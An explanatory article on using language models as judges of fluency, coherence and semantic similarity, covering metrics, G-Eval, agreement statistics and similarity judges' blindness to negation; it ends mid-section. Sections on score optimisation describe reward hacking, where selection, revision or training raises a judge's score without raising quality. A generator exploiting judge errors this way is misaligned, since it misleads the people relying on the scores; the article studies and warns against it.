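# Language models as judges of fluency and semantic similarity, and the use of their scores as optimisation targets

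## How a language model grades text, and how the grade becomes a target

Language models can grade text as well as write it. A developer gives the model a passage and a criterion, such as whether the passage reads naturally, and the model returns a score, or it is given two passages and picks the better one. The model that grades is called the judge, and the model whose writing it grades is the generator. Developers adopted judges because human graders are slow and expensive, and older automatic scores work poorly on open-ended writing, where many different answers can be good. *LLM-as-a-Judge / Autoraters*, an online primer for practitioners, lists the main uses: comparing models, filtering datasets, reranking candidate outputs, and supplying the reward in reinforcement learning, which trains a model to produce whatever scores higher. In reranking and training, the score is a target as well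 as a measurement, so the judge's mistakes affect the final text.

### Three questions about one paragraph

Suppose a clinic puts up this notice: "The clinic will close on Monday for repairs. Patients with appointments that day should ring to rebook. The pharmacy stays open." A language model rewrites it for the clinic's website:

> The clinic is shut on Monday for repairs. If you have an appointment that day, please ring us to arrange a new one. The pharmacy is shut too.

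The text is fluent because it reads easily. It is also coherent, because "that day" refers to Monday and each sentence follows from the one before. But it doesn't mean the same as the notice, and a patient who needs medicine on Monday will stay at home because of it.

A different rewrite has the opposite fault, keeping every fact but breaking the grammar: "Monday the clinic is close for repair. Patients who having appointment this day should ring for rebook. Pharmacy stay open." Coherence can also fail by itself. If the three original sentences are put in reverse order, each is still grammatical, but the reader meets "that day" before learning which day it is.

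Fluency is how grammatical and natural the wording of a text is, whatever it says. Coherence is how well its sentences fit together. *SummEval* (2020) had people rate summaries of news articles from 1 to 5, judging fluency on individual sentences and coherence on all the sentences together. Semantic similarity is how close two texts are in meaning, whatever their wording, so grading a text on it requires a second text for comparison.

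Naturalness is a less precise term. It usually means the part of fluency that grammar doesn't cover, which is whether a proficient speaker would phrase the text that way. But *Automating Text Naturalness Evaluation of NLG Systems* (2020) defines it as the likelihood that a person wrote the text, and the rating guidelines in *DEEPAMBIGQA* (2025) describe fluent text as free of awkward phrasing that might point to a machine or a non-native speaker. These are different requirements, because a paragraph can be idiomatic throughout and still be recognisably machine-written.

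Other studies define fluency differently. Under the fluency guideline in *LingGen* (2024), raters ignore factual correctness but consider logical flow, and a text with perfect grammar and flawed logic can score at most 3 out of 5. The clinic notice in reverse order could score 5 for fluency under SummEval's definition and no more than 3 under this one, so a fluency score means little without the wording of its criterion. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (2026), a meta-analysis of text-generation research from 2020 to 2025, collected 7,418 differently worded criteria and sorted them into a taxonomy of 117.

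### Word overlap, perplexity and embeddings

Before developers could ask a model for a grade, they computed scores such as BLEU, the classic score for machine translation. BLEU compares a translation with one or more professional translations, called references. Papineni (2002), in *Machine Translation Evaluation*, explained that BLEU counts the runs of one to four words that the translation shares with the references. It treats short runs as a sign of correct content and longer runs as a sign of fluency. BLEU then multiplies the result by a brevity penalty, which Papineni compared to a cheating detector, because without it a system could score well by outputting only the few words it was most confident about.

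BLEU misses meaning expressed in different words. A fluent translation that shares no words with the references scores zero, as Papineni acknowledged. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which the reference is "people like foreign cars" and BLEU ranks "people like visiting places abroad" above "consumers prefer imported cars".

Perplexity needs no reference. A language model reads the text and, at each token (a word or piece of a word), assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next. For a text of N tokens,

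perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log p(token i | all earlier tokens) ).

A perplexity of 10 means the model was about as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Low perplexity means the text was predictable to the model, and many researchers have used this predictability as a proxy for fluency.

But nonsense can be very predictable. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, took 2,786 passages from good Wikipedia articles and repeated their endings. When they repeated the last token twelve times, average perplexity under GPT-2 fell from 412 to 35, and perplexity rose for only 0.36% of the passages. Repeating the last ten tokens twelve times brought the average below 5. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (2024) used a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B, and also found low perplexity for repetitive,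 incoherent answers.

BERTScore is designed to measure how similar a candidate text is in meaning to a reference text. It uses embeddings, the lists of numbers that a neural network assigns to each token in its context. Tokens with similar uses get similar numbers, so "imported" can match "foreign". BERTScore pairs each reference token with the most similar candidate token and averages the similarities to get recall. It then does the same for each candidate token to get precision, and combines the two.

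Opposites also turn up in similar contexts. *Sentiment-Aware Measure (SAM) for Evaluating Sentiment Transfer by Machine Translation Systems* (2021) reports a BERTScore of 0.85 for a translation that differed from the reference only by a mix-up of "happiness" and "anger". That score is lower than it looks, since Zhang and colleagues found that raw scores occupy only a narrow part of the scale. Training a metric on human ratings does not always prevent such errors from scoring well. BLEURT-20, which was trained this way, gave 0.67 out of 1 to a paraphrase that negated its reference, in an example from *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (Anschütz, Lozano and Groh, 2023). Metrics like these can miss the error about the clinic's closed pharmacy for the same reason.

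### The parts of a judge call

A prompted judge uses instructions instead of a formula. To grade the clinic rewrite for fluency, a developer would send the judge the criterion ("how grammatical and natural is the wording? ignore whether it is true"), a scale such as 1 to 5, the text, and an output format, perhaps a whole number in a fixed field that a program can read. To grade it for meaning, the developer would add the original notice as the reference. The primer also recommends including an example text for each level of the scale, as trainers of human raters do, because without these examples one grader might give a 3 to a text that another would give a 4.

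The criterion needs the most careful wording. *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (2024) lists several definitions of fluency for judge models, from "quality of individual sentences" to a longer one that also mentions grammar, repetition, common usage and clear meaning. The longer definition is less ambiguous, but it makes the grade depend partly on meaning, when it was supposed to cover only wording.

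In pointwise judging, a model grades a single text on a scale. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) gives the judge a question, a generated answer and a correct answer as a reference, and the judge returns 0 for no alignment, 2 for partial alignment or 4 for exact alignment. The procedure repeats the call with the two answers in the opposite order, because position can affect the grade. It then divides each grade by 4 and averages the results, so grades of 4 and 2 give 0.75. Some methods, such as G-Eval, instead average over all the grades the judge might have given, weighted by their probabilities.

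In pairwise judging, the judge picks the better of two texts and can sometimes declare a tie. It doesn't have to apply a scale consistently across hundreds of texts, but this method can take many more calls. Grading ten drafts pointwise takes ten calls, while comparing every pair takes 45. Winning a comparison also doesn't show that a text is good, since both texts may be poor.

### Checking the judge against people

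The usual check is to have people grade the same texts and compare. Two statistics do most of the work. Rank correlation measures whether judge and people put the texts in the same order, with 1 for identical order, 0 for no relation and −1 for the reverse. (Pearson's correlation, which many papers report instead, measures how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line.) Cohen's kappa measures how often two graders reach the same verdict, after subtracting the agreement that chance would produce:

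kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Here is a made-up case with five texts on a 1–5 scale, where a text passes if it gets 3 or more.

| Text | Person | Judge | Person's verdict | Judge's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | fail | fail |
| B | 2 | 3 | fail | pass |
| C | 2 | 3 | fail | pass |
| D | 3 | 4 | pass | pass |
| E | 4 | 5 | pass | pass |

The judge scores every text one point too high, so it ranks the texts in the same order as the person and the rank correlation is 1. But their pass/fail verdicts agree on only three texts of five, or 0.6. The person passes 40% of texts and the judge 80%, so two graders passing texts at random at those rates would agree 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44 of the time. Kappa is therefore (0.6 − 0.44) / (1 − 0.44), or about 0.29. The judge also passes two of the three texts the person fails, a false-positive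 rate of 67%.

Which number matters depends on how the judge is used. This judge is flawless at picking the best of the five but nearly useless for filtering out bad text.

A judge's scores can correlate well with experts' scores without agreeing closely with them. Han and colleagues tested 54 language-model judges on 1,994 answers that three experts had also graded. Of these judges, 36 reached a correlation of 0.80 with the experts' average, but only 27 of those also passed a kappa test, which required a judge to agree with the experts at least about as closely as the experts agreed among themselves. Newer models did not always do better. Llama 3 70B had the highest correlation, at 0.880, while GPT-5's chat model reached 0.809.

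Judges can also be too strict. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge and human raters marked GPT-4o's answers to legal questions as correct or incorrect and agreed on 88.3% of them, a kappa of about 0.74. The judge rejected 15% of the answers that people accepted, often because they were underspecified, and accepted only about 3% of those that people rejected. Strictness is the safer error for anyone who plans to optimise against a judge, because rejecting a good draft wastes some computing time, whereas accepting a bad one sends it to readers or into training.

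Neither statistic includes a pass mark, so it has to be set by comparison with human raters, who also disagree with each other. Garces Arias, Blocher and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text*, had two people rate 300 passages for overall quality, including fluency and coherence, on a five-point scale. Their rank correlation was 0.518 and their kappa, with partial credit for near misses, was 0.324, although 82.7% of the ratings were within a point of each other. A judge that correlated at 0.5 with one of those raters would be doing about as well as the other rater, but the same correlation would be a poor result if the raters agreed almost perfectly.

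People tend to agree less on coherence than on fluency. In *One Prompt To Rule Them All* (2024), three raters of opinion summaries reached an agreement of 0.55 on fluency and 0.43 on coherence, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa but handles more than two raters. A second round raised agreement to 0.84 on fluency and 0.73 on coherence. Because the human standard depends on the rating procedure, a model judge can look better or worse depending on which round it is compared with.

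*EUDAIMONIA* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.71 between judge and people, compared with 0.76 between people, for labels of whether a response broke a rule. For pairwise judging, *MindTailor* (2026) takes its baseline for human agreement from a 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues, in which people agreed with each other about 63% of the time when ties counted and 81% when they didn't.

Any judge can make the same mistake every time, so consistent grades aren't necessarily accurate. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small judges, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, grade 300 answers three times each. The judges gave the identical score all three times for 97.3% and 92.3% of the answers, but their scores correlated with human ratings at only 0.275 and 0.340. The nine human raters correlated with each other at 0.967, which is remarkably high for ratings of this kind, so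 disagreement among the raters can't explain the judges' low correlations. These models are small by current standards, and stronger judges may well do better.

### From a score to a target

Developers optimise a judge's score in three ways. The simplest is selection, in which the generator writes several candidates and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Minimum Bayes risk decoding, used in machine translation, is a variant that keeps the candidate most similar to the others. The second is a refinement loop, in which the judge scores and criticises a draft, the generator revises it, and the cycle repeats. This can produce text that the generator would never have written in one attempt. The third is training, which changes the generator itself. In reinforcement learning, the algorithm adjusts the generator's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that high-scoring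 kinds of text become more likely in every later answer.

Choosing the highest-scoring draft is enough to show what goes wrong, because it favours drafts the judge overrates as well as good drafts. Suppose four drafts have true qualities of 7, 6, 6 and 5 out of 10, and the judge's errors on them are −1, 0, +2 and −1. The errors average zero, so the judge is unbiased. The scores are 6, 6, 8 and 4, so the third draft is chosen over the first, which is the best.

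Choosing the best-scoring draft from a larger pool tends to increase both the draft's true quality and the judge's error in its favour. Suppose the judge's score is true quality plus error, and the two vary independently from draft to draft, each following a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point. The judge's correlation with true quality is then about 0.71, which most researchers would be pleased to report. On average, the best-scoring of 16 drafts will score 2.5 points above the mean, and the best of 100 about 3.5 points above it. In both cases, half of the apparent gain is error.

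The text keeps improving only while the score's errors are unrelated to quality. Suppose a generator gets stuck repeating itself in one draft out of a hundred, and the score, like perplexity, rates such drafts above all others. Taking the first draft gives a broken text 1% of the time, but taking the best-scoring of 100 gives one 63% of the time, the chance that at least one of the hundred is broken. A check against human ratings on a modest sample of ordinary drafts might include no broken text at all, in which case the score would pass.

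A proxy score is a measurable score that stands in for the quality people want. Reward hacking is raising the proxy score without raising that quality, or while lowering it. The term doesn't imply that the generator intends this, since a search for high scores is enough to cause it. Garces Arias and colleagues describe a familiar example in which optimising only for a likelihood-based score, called "coherence" in that literature, often produces repetitive text.

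Repeating the grading with the same judge will not expose the problem. Averaging repeated grades removes random variation, but Tiwari's judges varied very little. Their errors were stable responses to particular texts, and stable errors are the kind that selection, revision and training can accumulate. The check has to come from people or from a held-out judge, meaning one that had no part in selecting, revising or training the outputs. Even a held-out judge helps only to the extent that its errors differ from those of the judge whose score went up.

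## G-Eval: scoring the coherence and fluency of summaries

*G-Eval* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) combined most of the parts of a judge call into one procedure and tested it on news summaries that people had already rated. The procedure grades pointwise, on one criterion at a time, and needs no reference summary. The Microsoft team used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as judges. Newer models have long since surpassed both, so the results describe the judges of 2023, but the method works with any model.

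### From a prompt to a weighted score

The developer starts with a task description and a criterion. In the description, the developer instructs the judge to rate one summary of a news article on one metric. For coherence, the criterion is "the collective quality of all sentences", rated from 1 to 5, with a longer explanation that a summary should build from sentence to sentence and not just list related facts.

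The judge then writes its own marking instructions. The developer adds the words "Evaluation Steps:" to the prompt, and the model continues with a numbered list. For coherence it produced three steps:

1. Read the article and identify its main topic and key points.
2. Compare the summary with the article, and check that it covers the key points in a clear and logical order.
3. Give a score from 1 to 5.

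This saves the developer from writing detailed instructions for every criterion, but step 2 checks whether the summary covers the key points, which is a matter of content rather than coherence. A perfectly coherent summary can leave out half of them.

For grading, the judge gets the description, the criterion, the steps, the article and the summary. The prompt ends with a form that has a blank after the word "Coherence", where the judge writes only a number.

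G-Eval doesn't use that number directly. It uses the probability of each number the judge could have written. If the possible ratings are s1 to sn, and p(si) is the probability of rating si,

score = Σ p(si) × si.

Suppose the judge would write 3 with probability 0.1, 4 with probability 0.6 and 5 with probability 0.3. The score is 0.1 × 3 + 0.6 × 4 + 0.3 × 5 = 4.2.

The weighting is meant to break ties. Liu and colleagues noticed that one rating, such as 3 on a five-point scale, often dominated a judge's output, and that judges usually answered in whole numbers even when the prompt requested decimals. Suppose a second summary has probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 for ratings of 3, 4 and 5. Its most likely rating is again 4, so plain scoring would usually give both summaries the same score, but its weighted score is 3.8.

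GPT-4's token probabilities were not available at the time, so Liu and colleagues collected 20 answers for each summary and used the share that gave each rating as an estimate of its probability. This adds some random error. In the first example above, an average of 20 answers has a standard error of about 0.13, which is small enough to distinguish 4.2 from 3.8 most of the time but too large to distinguish 4.2 from 4.1 reliably. The weighting also cannot correct a judge that puts most of its probability on the wrong rating.

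### Agreement with expert raters

The human ratings come from SummEval, in which experts rated summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles on fluency, coherence, consistency (whether the facts match the article) and relevance (whether the summary picks out the important content). The table gives the rank correlations Liu and colleagues reported between those ratings and several automatic scores. ROUGE-L is a word-overlap score like BLEU, and UniEval is a smaller, specialised evaluation model.

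| Scoring method | Coherence | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.128 | 0.105 |
| BERTScore | 0.284 | 0.193 |
| UniEval | 0.575 | 0.449 |
| GPT-3.5 with G-Eval | 0.440 | 0.424 |
| GPT-4 with a bare request for a score | 0.513 | 0.447 |
| GPT-4 with G-Eval | 0.582 | 0.506 |

GPT-4 with G-Eval came first on both criteria, but on coherence it was barely ahead of UniEval. (The paper gives its average over all four criteria as 0.514, although the four figures it lists average about 0.54.)

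The model contributed more to the correlation with human ratings than the procedure did. GPT-4 achieved most of that correlation when asked only for a score from 1 to 5, without the description, the criterion or the steps. Leaving out only the model-written steps lowered its correlation to 0.564 for coherence and 0.483 for fluency. Leaving out only the weighting lowered the correlation for coherence to 0.560 and left the one for fluency practically unchanged at 0.505. The weighting mattered much more for GPT-3.5, whose correlations fell to 0.359 for coherence and 0.339 for fluency without it.

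Liu and colleagues also tested G-Eval on conversational replies, where the criteria included naturalness. GPT-4's scores had a rank correlation with human ratings of 0.565 for naturalness and 0.605 for coherence. GPT-3.5's correlations were slightly lower, at 0.539 and 0.544.

The correlation between a judge's scores and human ratings depends on how much the texts vary in quality as well as on the judge's accuracy, so even an accurate judge can have a correlation of only 0.5 or 0.6, or lower, if nearly all the texts are about equally good. Suppose the judge and the human rater each perceive a summary's true fluency with an independent error whose standard deviation is half a point. If true fluency varies between summaries with a standard deviation of one point, the two sets of scores will correlate at 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.8. If nearly all the summaries are fluent and the standard deviation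 is only 0.3 points, the correlation drops to 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.25), or about 0.26, even though the judge is just as accurate.

Whole-number ratings make this worse. If people give 90 of 100 summaries the top mark for fluency, at least 81% of all pairs are tied in the human ratings, and no judge can put those pairs in the right order. Ties probably affected the fluency figure more than the coherence figure, because summarisers of that period mostly produced grammatical sentences but varied more in how well they organised them.

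Another test on SummEval fits this explanation. *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* had GPT-4 write an analysis of each summary before rating it, and reports a higher Pearson correlation with the experts for fluency (0.617) than for coherence (0.572). Pearson's correlation depends on how far apart the scores are, so a few badly broken summaries can raise it even when most of the others are tied near the top. The prompts also differed, so the choice of statistic may not fully explain why the two studies' results differ. The two studies don't support a general claim that GPT-4 judged either coherence or fluency better than the other.

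### Does a fluency score measure fluency?

A judge's fluency scores can correlate well with human ratings even if the judge isn't grading fluency specifically. Systems that write grammatical summaries also tend to organise them well and choose the right content, so a judge that graded general quality under every criterion would correlate with the human ratings on all four.

*Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* found signs that language models mix up the criteria they are asked to score. GPT-3.5's scores for one criterion sometimes correlated better with people's ratings for a different criterion than for the same one, and its written analyses of fluency included remarks about other qualities. Its scores for the four criteria also rose and fell together much more than the experts' ratings did. GPT-4's scores agreed with the experts' ratings considerably better than GPT-3.5's,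 but its scores for different criteria seemed even harder to tell apart.

Correlations can't settle the matter, because the qualities do go together in ordinary summaries. So the researchers damaged good texts in one respect at a time and checked which scores fell. They started with 400 summaries of news and dialogues, 300 paraphrases and 300 descriptions of tabular data. GPT-4 had written or improved most of these texts, and GPT-3.5, acting as the judge, gave them around 5 out of 5 on every criterion. The researchers then made 18 damaged versions of each text. Simple rules produced four kinds of damage, such as misspelling words or swapping sentences, and GPT-4 produced the rest from handwritten examples. Forty annotators checked a sample to confirm which criteria each kind of damage should affect. When they had detailed definitions, their answers matched the researchers' expectations 94.4%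 of the time.

The table shows how many points GPT-3.5 took off, on average, for five kinds of damage. The last column is for non-contradiction, the criterion that the text doesn't conflict with its source.

| Damage to the text | Fluency | Coherence | Non-contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | 3.27 | 1.16 | 1.22 |
| Unnatural word order | 1.30 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| Sentences in the wrong order | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
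| Wrong connecting words, such as "therefore" | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| Facts that conflict with the source | 2.80 | 2.91 | 3.68 |

A false statement in good English lowered a text's fluency score by 2.80 points, more than twice as much as unnatural word order did. The coherence scores were even worse. They hardly changed when the sentences were out of order or the connecting words made no sense, which are the faults coherence scores are meant to measure, but they fell by more than a point for bad spelling. These figures suggest that GPT-3.5 would barely have lowered the coherence score of the clinic notice in reverse order, and might well have lowered the fluency score of the version that wrongly said the pharmacy was closed.

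The prompt's definition of fluency mentioned repetition, but GPT-3.5 deducted only 0.20 points for it, and the human annotators also tended to overlook it.

GPT-4, which the researchers ran on a fifth of the texts, was better than GPT-3.5 at detecting the damage it was supposed to penalise, but worse at ignoring damage unrelated to the criterion, especially bad grammar and contradictions. Prometheus, a 13-billion-parameter model trained specifically as a judge, did worst at both. A more capable judge could therefore agree more closely with people overall and still be worse at keeping the criteria separate.

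This may not matter much for ranking summarisers, but it matters a great deal when the score becomes a target. Suppose a developer uses a judge like GPT-3.5 to select or train for coherence, and that repairing a fault restores as many points as the damage removed. The generator would then gain 1.16 points of coherence for correcting the spelling, nearly eight times the 0.15 points it would gain for putting the sentences in the right order. Liu and colleagues warned of a related danger, that a model trained on G-Eval's scores could overfit to the judge's own criteria. They connected this with GPT-4's tendency to score model-written summaries above human ones.

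The same problem appeared in a later comparison of general chat answers. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) studied Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user queries on which a judge compares each model's answer with a baseline answer. Four judges (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5 Turbo, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1-32B) each scored the answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict. Although the judges were instructed not to mix the criteria, the rank correlation between the scores was above 0.93 for most pairs of criteria.

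That is very high for qualities that should sometimes conflict, such as completeness and conciseness. But Feuer and colleagues had no human ratings on the same five criteria, so some of the correlation may be real, because a correct answer is often complete too. Their criteria didn't include fluency or coherence, and the closest was style. The result shows that the pattern isn't limited to news summaries or to GPT-3.5, but it doesn't show how well these judges separate fluency from coherence.

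Feuer and colleagues also checked whether the overall verdicts followed from the five scores. They fitted a statistical model that predicted each verdict from the scores and measured how much variation it left unexplained. The unexplained share was 26.2% for GPT-4o-mini, while for DeepSeek-R1-32B it was 70.8% when the judge reasoned before answering and around 90% when it didn't. Much of what determined those verdicts was outside the listed criteria, so a developer who optimised the overall verdict would not know what they were rewarding.

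### Separate calls, clearer definitions and calibration

Feuer and colleagues concluded that scoring all the criteria together had not caused these judges' failures. When they scored the criteria one at a time, the raw scores changed dramatically but the ranking of the models stayed the same. G-Eval's prompt already covers only one metric per call, and the judge in the damage tests also scored each text against one criterion at a time. Separate calls are still sensible, because they stop one score from influencing the next within the same answer. But they don't ensure that the judge applies the criterion, and a developer who switches to them will have to reset any pass mark.

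Another reply is to define the criteria better. *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* compared several versions of each definition, from the bare term to a description of every point on the scale. GPT-3.5 gave nearly the same scores with every version, and similar patterns remained even when the prompt contained no criterion. The researchers suspect that the model relies on what it already associates with a word like "fluency". Detail still helped a little, as full definitions made scores for different criteria less alike than bare terms did. Definitions also made a real difference for unfamiliar terms such as "non-hallucination". Human annotators, by contrast, gave judgments closer to what the researchers intended when the definitions were more detailed.

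The researchers also told the judge to consider only the stated criterion, which brought slight, unstable improvements. They tried having it list the relevant errors before scoring, having it check its own evaluation for irrelevant considerations, and showing it the definitions of the other criteria for contrast. Each helped somewhat, but none worked well in all cases.

Grading fluency doesn't require the source text, so the source can be left out of the fluency prompt. This should prevent many of the cases where the judge marks down fluency because a summary contradicts its source, since the judge can't detect the contradiction without knowing what the source says. It also doesn't rely on the judge following instructions. Spelling mistakes could still lower the coherence score.

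Calibration on human ratings is the most promising reply in principle, and the simplest of several ways to do it is to put examples with human ratings into the prompt. *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* reports a test of this with GPT-3.5 on SummEval, using examples chosen to cover the range of human ratings evenly. With five examples, the model's Pearson correlation with the experts rose from 0.406 to 0.474 for fluency but fell from 0.581 to 0.505 for coherence. With one example, both correlations fell.

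A developer can instead correct the scores afterwards by fitting a formula that predicts human ratings from the judge's scores. If the judge always scores one point too high, the formula removes the error entirely. But a formula that only stretches or shifts one score leaves the texts in the same order, so it can't turn a measure of general quality into a measure of fluency.

Calibration can separate fluency from coherence only if the judge's scores already distinguish them. The formula would have to combine several scores, for example by subtracting part of the coherence score from the fluency score. When the scores are very highly correlated, hardly anything is left after the subtraction. Suppose two scores each have a variance of 1 and correlate at 0.93. The variance of their difference is 2 × (1 − 0.93) = 0.14, and random error making up just 7% of each score's variance would account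 for all of it.

The damage test is therefore a better check than a correlation for anyone who plans to optimise a score. It takes a few dozen good texts, each damaged in one known way, and shows which changes raise the judge's score. It should come before calibration, because calibrating a coherence score is pointless if the score doesn't change when the sentences are reordered.

### Judges in 2025 and 2026

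Recent judges can agree with people on fluency much more closely than G-Eval, whose correlation was 0.506. In *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026) used DeepSeek V4 Flash to score answers from language models in which they had altered a stored fact. The judge had to write a short rationale, then give a score from 0 to 5 using a description of each level, choosing the lower score when in doubt. On 100 answers that people rated with the same instructions, the Pearson correlation for fluency was 0.861 and the rank correlation was 0.753. The averages were also close, at 4.34 for the judge and 4.39 for the people.

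Part of that improvement may come from the texts. Altering a fact can badly damage a model's prose. After one kind of alteration, the judge's average fluency score for Mistral 7B fell from 98.6 to 21.4 out of 100. Judges and people easily agree on garbled and repetitive answers, and even a few of these would widen the spread of ratings and raise the correlation. On SummEval, a narrow spread probably lowered it. The gap between 0.861 and 0.753 supports this explanation, since Pearson's correlation gives more weight to extreme cases. There is therefore little reason to expect a correlation of 0.86 on a set of competent summaries.

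Ye and colleagues also defined fluent text broadly, as natural, coherent and free of repetition. Their figure covers all three qualities together, so it doesn't show how well the judge would assess coherence alone, or whether it could distinguish coherence from fluency.

Developers sometimes use G-Eval's prompt on new kinds of text without checking its scores against human ratings again. In *GenerationPrograms*, Wan, Hirsch and colleagues (2025) built a system that answers questions by writing each sentence separately from identified source sentences. This makes the sources easy to cite but could easily make the answer disjointed. They used G-Eval's prompt to compare the system's answers with those of a conventional method on 45 questions. Both methods scored 3.0 out of 5 for coherence and 1.3 out of 3 for fluency, and Wan and colleagues concluded there was no significant difference.

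The answers may well have been equally coherent, but a judge that can't detect disjointed sentences could produce the same tie. Liu and colleagues had noticed that on some tasks a single rating, such as 3, dominates a judge's scores. The fluency score of 1.3 is even stranger, because it is close to the bottom of the scale and GPT-4o wrote the text for both methods.

A small human check could have helped to decide between these explanations, but the paper includes one only for correctness. The conventional method had scored higher on a word-overlap measure of correctness, 39.9 to 32.3, but two people who rated a sample of 25 questions scored the new system higher, 4.3 to 3.8 out of 5.

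## Semantic similarity: can a judge notice a small change of meaning?

Word overlap is a poor measure of similarity in meaning, which may be why the word-overlap scores for Wan and colleagues' two systems did not match the human ratings. A judge of semantic similarity has to compare what the texts claim, and this is hardest when a long text differs from the original by one small edit.

### Opposite claims in nearly the same words

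The Jaccard index, a simple overlap score, divides the number of distinct words two texts share by the number that appear in either. "The pharmacy will be open on Monday" and its negation, "The pharmacy will not be open on Monday", share seven of eight words, which gives 0.88. "On Monday you can visit the pharmacy as usual" agrees with the first sentence but shares only four of twelve words with it, which gives 0.33.

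Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, found the same pattern in a set of test instructions. Reversed instructions had an average overlap of about 0.72 with the original, and faithful rewrites about 0.06. People usually reverse a sentence by changing a word or two, but restate it by replacing nearly every word.

Embedding measures often make the same mistake. Frias changed "Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness" to "Administer the study drug...", and the two versions had a similarity of 0.96 out of 1. The software Frias was auditing flagged a rewrite only if its similarity to the original fell below 0.60, and it flagged none of 56 edits that changed the meaning. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), a sentence about grant funding scored 0.98 against its negation, but only 0.96 against a version that added "very well".

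Embeddings contain some information about reversals. When Frias compared reversals with paraphrases that had equally high overlap in wording, the two best of nine embedding setups scored a paraphrase above a reversal roughly 80% to 90% of the time, though each comparison used only ten pairs of each kind. In ordinary writing the overlap isn't equal, so a fixed cut-off for the similarity score mostly reflects wording.

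### One altered sentence in a Wikipedia passage

Aksoy, Sabrio and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks*, tested whether language-model judges do better. They took passages of 1 to 19 sentences from English Wikipedia, altered one sentence in each, and asked a judge how similar the two versions were. A program made three kinds of change:

- **Negation.** It inserted "not" at the main verb, so "Caesar was a Roman general" became "Caesar was not a Roman general".
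- **Name replacement.** It replaced a person, place, language or date with another of the same type from elsewhere in the article.
- **Conjunction swap.** It changed "and" to "or", or the reverse.

The altered sentence had between zero and nine sentences before it and between zero and nine after it, which makes 100 possible positions. In half of the tests the surrounding sentences came from the same article, and in the other half they came from an unrelated one. Both versions had the same surroundings, so only one sentence differed. Each judge scored at least 100 pairs for every combination, for a total of at least 60,000 pairs.

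The seven judges were GPT-4o, three versions of GPT-5.6 (Sol, Luna and Terra), Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Gemma 4 (a smaller, open-weight model). All are recent except GPT-4o, which dates from 2024.

The prompt told the judge to compare underlying concepts and ideas, not word choice or syntax, and to give a score from 0 to 100. It described four bands:

| Score | Meaning of the band |
|---|---|
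| 0–25 | Significantly different meaning |
| 26–50 | Some overlap, but the differences outweigh the similarities |
| 51–75 | The similarities outweigh the differences, which are still not trivial |
| 76–100 | Identical or nearly identical meaning |

Each description also mentions subject matter, topic and context. Negating one sentence in a passage changes none of these, so a judge using this scale has a reason to score the passage highly.

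### How the scores varied

Every judge deducted the most points for negation, fewer for a replaced name and the fewest for a swapped conjunction. When the whole text was a single sentence, the average similarity score between a sentence and its negation ranged from 18 (GPT-4o and Gemma) to 52 (GPT-5.6 Sol). These judges clearly reacted to negation, while the embedding measures mostly did not.

The test can't show whether the judges understood negation. As Aksoy and colleagues point out, the program always inserted the word "not", so a judge could do well by treating any new "not" as a major change. They also didn't test changes of quantity or changes from "must" to "should", the two kinds of edit that the software audited by Frias handled worst.

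Negating one sentence lowers the score much less in a longer text. In passages of 15 to 19 sentences, GPT-5.6 Sol gave 99% of the pairs with a negated sentence a score of 90 or more, while GPT-4o did so for 16%. A score of 90 is defensible, since at least 14 sentences are unchanged. But a developer who used GPT-5.6 Sol and accepted every rewrite that scored 90 or more would accept almost all of the rewrites with a negated sentence.

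The judges also used the scale differently. With the original surroundings, the average scores for conjunction swaps and negations were 37 points apart for GPT-4o and 15 for Gemma, but only 5 or 6 for the GPT-5.6 models. A gap of 5 points is hard to detect in a single score, because when the judges scored the same single-sentence pairs twice, their two scores differed by 2.5 to 10.8 points on average, depending on the judge.

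GPT-4o and Gemma deducted up to 5 or 6 more points when the altered sentence came early in the passage. The other judges showed little position bias, and some deducted slightly more for later changes. If a developer trained a generator on scores from a judge like Gemma, a false statement near the end would lower the generator's score less than the same statement in the opening.

Unrelated surroundings raised the scores in almost all settings, by 1 to 10 points on average for negation. Aksoy and colleagues suggest that related sentences can contradict the altered one. For example, if a passage denies that Caesar was a general and then describes his campaigns, the error is easier to notice. But the first version of their paper, from April 2026, found that unrelated surroundings lowered the scores, and suggested that related context helps a judge dismiss the change as minor. The revised version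 used seven judges instead of five and a more natural way of inserting negations, so it is unclear what reversed the result. It would be unwise to rely on either result without testing the judge in question.

### Three definitions of sameness

Whether 90 is too high for a passage with one reversed claim depends on what "similar" means. The best-known definition comes from the Semantic Textual Similarity (STS) benchmark, in which people rated sentence pairs from 0 to 5. A 5 means the sentences are completely equivalent, and a 4 means only unimportant details differ. A 3 means they are roughly equivalent, but important information differs or is missing. A 2 means they share some details, a 1 means they share only a topic, and a 0 means they are completely dissimilar.

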